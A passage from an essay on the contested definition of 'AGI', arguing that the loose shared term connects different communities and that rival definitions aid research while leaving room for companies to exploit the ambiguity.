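Despite these conflicts, the shared term "AGI" helps people who want to build it, predict it or prevent it notice that their questions are connected. They are all concerned with much the same prospect, machines that can do most of what human minds do. The engineer who gives the office system a memory might call this progress in continual learning, while a security expert might call it a greater capacity for long attacks. If they used only separate, precise terms for each purpose, they might not find out that they were discussing the same change.

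People use other loose words without agreeing on a single definition. Insurers define "war" in their policies because they have to know when to pay, but historians and diplomats can keep using the word without adopting that definition.

Disagreement can also be productive. In *When I say … essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) draws on Gallie to argue that medical education's long search for agreed definitions of its core concepts is largely misdirected, and that competition between rival uses helps a field to develop. Something similar has happened with AGI. Chollet's objection to measuring skill led to new tests of learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues' profile drew attention to the lack of long-term memory. If researchers had settled on OpenAI's definition early, both might have seemed irrelevant.

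This argument works best for research, where a bad definition wastes some effort but rival researchers can keep testing their own definitions. It doesn't help a judge deciding whether one company owes another money, or stop people from exploiting the ambiguity. A company can raise money for a machine that does everything, announce that AGI has arrived when a system does most office work, and then dismiss warnings about that system because it isn't superintelligent. This would be harder if the company were asked, before it built the office system, whether such a system would count as AGI.
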